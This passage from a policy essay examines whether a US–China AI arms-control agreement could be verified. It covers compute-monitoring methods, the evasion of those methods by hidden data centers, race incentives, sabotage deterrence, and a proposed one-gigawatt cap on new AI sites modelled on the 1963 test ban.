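None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to find out, three technical and three human. The technical ones are security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The human ones are whistleblowers, interviews and spying. A technical check on a training run might work like this:

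1. The developer declares what the chips did and saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the training on computers that both sides trust. If the result does not match the next saved copy, the declaration is false.
3. Power meters give a separate estimate of how much computing the site did. A total well above the declared amount suggests hidden work.

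This kind of sampling is much cheaper than visiting the sites of suspicious tremors. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the intervals and inspectors repeated 50 of them, the inspectors would have about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one falsified interval. But a dishonest developer could design code and data to fool the test. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work with loyal and frightened staff.

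### What would escape

How much a hidden site matters depends on the threshold. The table shows how long a secret site would need to break each ban, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its maximum speed.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | about 10 months | about 800 years |
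| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | about 10 months |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly safe, because a site small enough to escape satellites would need about eight years to exceed the limit, but a building that looks like a supermarket could hold enough chips to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. This is why MIRI wants its treaty to cover any cluster of 16 H100-equivalents or more. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a government would have to account for nearly every chip in the country to be sure that nobody had more than 16.

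A very large data center is easier to detect than a small or hidden training run, much as an atmospheric nuclear test was easier to detect in 1963 than a small underground one. The comparison is imperfect because debris from an atmospheric test proved that a bomb had exploded, whereas a photograph of a data center does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

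If engineers learn to train models over slow connections, a developer could also hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites, much as a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a cavity. MIRI's Aaron Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a treaty might have to ban research on such methods so that compliance can still be verified.

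Progress in algorithms, the methods developers use to train models, is the hardest thing to check. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers still need large clusters to find out which ideas work at scale.

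Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 10²⁴ in ten years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold toward levels that nobody can check. The ban on atmospheric tests did not have this problem, because it defined prohibited tests by where they took place.

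Even a perfect record of the computing would not show how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show that a model is harmless.

### Would inspectors learn too much?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Countries accepted inspectors at nuclear power plants partly because inspecting a plant reveals little about a country's forces. The same AI model may serve banks, factories and the army, so inspectors who examined it closely might learn both industrial and military secrets. This is an especially severe form of the transparency–security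 trade-off described in Coe and Vaynman's earlier work.

The best reply is that sealed equipment could check the records and report only whether a rule had been broken, so inspectors would learn almost nothing else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible under those conditions. Baker and colleagues design their methods with this in mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier judgment by Baker that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was.

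That seems plausible for chips and large sites, but much less so for research. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, objects that both powers already make enormous efforts to break into each other's AI systems, and that inspections would invite more of it. He invests in AI companies, but his objection is sound. A spy would want to install the same device that an inspector would use to record traffic between chips. Each government would have to trust equipment that its rival helped design, and no such equipment has yet passed a serious test.

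### What soldiers and companies would give up

Militaries want AI for intelligence, targeting, command and the control of drones. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. A broad limit would therefore require both armed forces to give up something they value. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use requires them to give up very little, which may be why it was the first to win agreement.

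In 1963 the only important civilian project at stake was the Atomic Energy Commission's hope of digging canals with nuclear bombs, and the negotiators dropped it. A cap on AI would affect companies that may invest up to $9 trillion over five years, according to a figure in Niall Ferguson's essay. These companies also run the AI laboratories, so a government can't simply order its own scientists to stop.

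American public opinion would be less of an obstacle. Niall Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans, including almost 80 percent of Trump voters, said AI needs more regulation. But a political action committee backed by a co-founder of OpenAI has raised more than $125 million to oppose regulation. In May the White House postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, and Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. He signed a weaker version on June 2.

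Kennedy faced a similar problem with the Joint Chiefs and won them over by promising a large program of underground tests. A president could make a similar bargain with AI companies by leaving their existing products alone, but Trump has so far shown little wish to do so. Xi has no Senate to persuade, but he would still need the cooperation of his security services. Their head, Chen Yixin, recently called for "special protection of national strategic assets," which would be hard to reconcile with admitting foreign inspectors.

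### Will Beijing negotiate from behind?

China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that China, like the Soviet Union before it, will not discuss control seriously until it has comparable capabilities. Cold War history supports this argument. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on missiles in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had caught up. A cap on AI today would similarly lock in an American lead.

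Niall Ferguson concludes the opposite, that China should negotiate now because its weakness exposes it to American attack. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also expect a weaker China to want limits, but they consider this a trick to slow the leader while China catches up.

Recent behavior fits these two views better than the "before parity" argument. China published an action plan in 2025 calling for international cooperation on AI, and at the White House in September 2026 Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them. But a government can safely propose limits it expects the other side to refuse, as Khrushchev did when he offered to disband all armies. Nobody has tested China with a specific offer that would bind both countries.

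The test ban suggests a way to reconcile these views. Although the Soviet Union was in a weaker position, it signed because the treaty did not fix the size of anyone's arsenal. China might likewise accept a modest limit now while refusing a cap on AI capability. China Books Review itself recommends some early steps, including a waiting period after a new model crosses an agreed threshold, to give defenders time to repair their software.

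Parity might help the two countries sign an agreement but make it harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause in which the follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep installing chips for ordinary business during the pause, so the same secret effort begun after two years would take less than six months.

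As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, monitoring stops being worth the cost after about 19 months, or almost 32 if it is half as expensive. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism matters for any long pause, such as the five-year stop that the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes for the two countries in Plan A.

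### Who would have to agree?

The American and Chinese governments could do a great deal to restrain AI, because their companies lead the field and the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of firms in friendly countries. Niall Ferguson suggests that the two powers use this position to keep models as capable as Mythos out of other hands, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted nuclear weapons.

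This plan has little time to work. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, and once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no treaty can recall it. Charles Ferguson notes that thousands of such models are already available on a single website.

Vaynman and Volpe think two governments are too few in any case, and propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, rather than to limit AI itself. They could use separate hardware or a digital watermark, for example, so that later agreements had something to count. Vaynman and Volpe cite rockets as a precedent. Governments put nuclear missiles in hardened silos and launched satellites from open pads for practical reasons, which let outsiders tell them apart. But a military with something to hide could leave off the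 watermark, and checking for that would require the inspections the plan was meant to avoid.

### Would they race even at high risk?

A more pessimistic argument is that the prize for winning the AI race is too large for these conditions to matter. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that advanced AI is unsafe but are more afraid of losing the race. Both keep racing because the winner would keep the prize but share the risk with everyone else.

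A simple calculation shows what this claim depends on. Suppose each country values ruin for everyone at 0, winning the race at 100 and losing it at 40. Without the danger of ruin, two racers with equal chances would each expect 70. Suppose they also get 70 each if both hold back. The chance of ruin is 50 percent if both race and 25 percent if only one does, and a country that races alone wins if ruin is avoided. If its rival races, a country can expect 35 by racing and 30 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it can expect 75 by racing and 70 by holding back. Each country should therefore race whatever its rival does, even though both would be twice as well off if neither raced.

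In this example, holding back becomes the better choice once the risk of ruin from both countries racing passes 60 percent. However, the argument is correct if leaders believe that losing the race would be as bad as ruin, because a country whose rival races should then race at any risk short of certainty.

There are good reasons to doubt that belief. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not reliably let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could add decoys, move its missiles or disconnect its systems. A country that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade. But Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. AI companies seeking investment have a strong incentive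 to describe the gains from winning the race as enormous.

The speed of change also makes restraint harder, since a limit may become obsolete while negotiators are still defining it. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement on military use could stay relevant for years. This argument is convincing for AI in nuclear command systems, but less so for models that can attack computer networks as soon as they are trained.

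### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts and regulators would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would excuse its own companies. They say inspectors could not correct this imbalance, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no visible change. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, tools and talent.

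Their point about inspection is a strong objection to rules on how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on chips and buildings, which inspectors can count. Their own policy also depends on knowing where chips go, and they acknowledge that many chips get past current export controls. A registry that tracked each chip would help enforce either policy.

They also cite the Soviet record of breaking treaties. Both superpowers violated the test ban by letting radioactive debris drift abroad, but neither resumed testing in the open air. Cheating matters most when it gives one side a decisive advantage before the other can respond, and there is less to gain from cheating on a modest limit.

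### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers would rely on threats instead of promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals could start with cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centers. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try. The approach is attractive because it needs no treaty or inspectors.

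But it needs good intelligence. A government would have to know that its rival was close to a breakthrough, and spies as well as inspectors would miss small or hidden sites. A mistake could start a war. One official said the false report about the Chinese ship nearly did. Mueller adds that small covert attacks are hard to trace and therefore hard to deter. American AI facilities are also numerous and privately owned, so keeping them vulnerable enough to reassure Beijing would not be easy.

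Fear of falling behind could also make sabotage more likely. China Books Review expects China's incentive to sabotage to grow as it falls further behind. Niall Ferguson worries that Beijing might instead seize Taiwan's chip factories. Threats of sabotage would probably work best as a punishment for breaking an agreed limit, because the two sides would already have agreed on what counts as going too far.

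### More talks, or a complete halt

Lonergan classes the 2026 agreements as confidence-building measures and adds that they would not change the balance of AI power. The hotline also limited nothing, and the test ban that followed within two months did not grow out of it. Negotiators had been working on the ban separately for five years, and no comparable AI negotiation is under way.

Experts also disagree about whether the new dialogue should seek limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to produce constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a discussion of risks as an arms control negotiation. The objection is reasonable as a description of the talks, but they will not produce limits if the two governments never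 discuss them.

Supporters of a halt think modest steps miss the danger. If the main risk is losing control of a system smarter than its makers, an agreement that lets both countries build one a little later does not solve the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's draft, would have inspectors verify that chips run only permitted work. One method is to limit the speed of connections between chips, so that they could still run existing models but large-scale training would be impractical.

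A halt on training would not stop research, so the draft restricts research too. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including automatic review of companies' code, rewards for informers, and international search warrants. Scher expects criminal penalties to reduce research on advanced AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

The logic is consistent, since a limit on computing power alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. But such a treaty would require far more than the comprehensive test ban, which failed after the Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Leaders would probably have to fear AI itself more than each other to agree to an AI treaty this demanding.

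### A test ban for data centers

If the two countries wanted a limit as modest and easy to check as the 1963 treaty, they might agree not to open any new AI site that draws more than one gigawatt. Larger sites already operating could continue but not grow. Each side would check the other by satellite, and neither would be allowed to disguise cooling equipment or power lines. Either could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

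| | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cap on AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Tests in the air, in space and under water | New AI sites above one gigawatt |
| How each side checks | Debris, sound and seismic waves | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power lines |
| Benefit to the public | Less fallout | Less pressure on local land and electricity |
| How the race continues | Underground tests | More sites, better chips, better algorithms |

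Checking compliance with the cap would be fairly easy, because a one-gigawatt site is 100 times larger than the smallest that satellites reliably find. The cap might also attract supporters who don't care about the arms race, as the test ban attracted people worried about fallout. Niall Ferguson reports that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

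The terms would still cause arguments. China generates electricity easily but has less efficient chips, so a limit on electrical power would restrict China more than it would restrict the United States. China might prefer to count computing capacity, which satellites can't see. Negotiators would also have to decide when several neighboring buildings count as one site.

The cap would leave most of the race unrestricted. A permitted site could hold about a million H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, at the speed assumed earlier. If new chips did twice as much work for the same electricity, the time would fall to about two weeks. Companies could link several permitted sites, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile after SALT I froze the number of launchers. Research, existing models and military uses would continue.

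A cap on training runs would do more to slow AI, and negotiators could model it on the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *Article IV*, If Anyone Builds It's draft article on training, proposes such a cap and refers to the 1963 treaty in its notes. But satellites can't measure a training run. Governments would have to let foreign equipment or inspectors into their most valuable data centers, and neither the United States nor China has indicated that it would.
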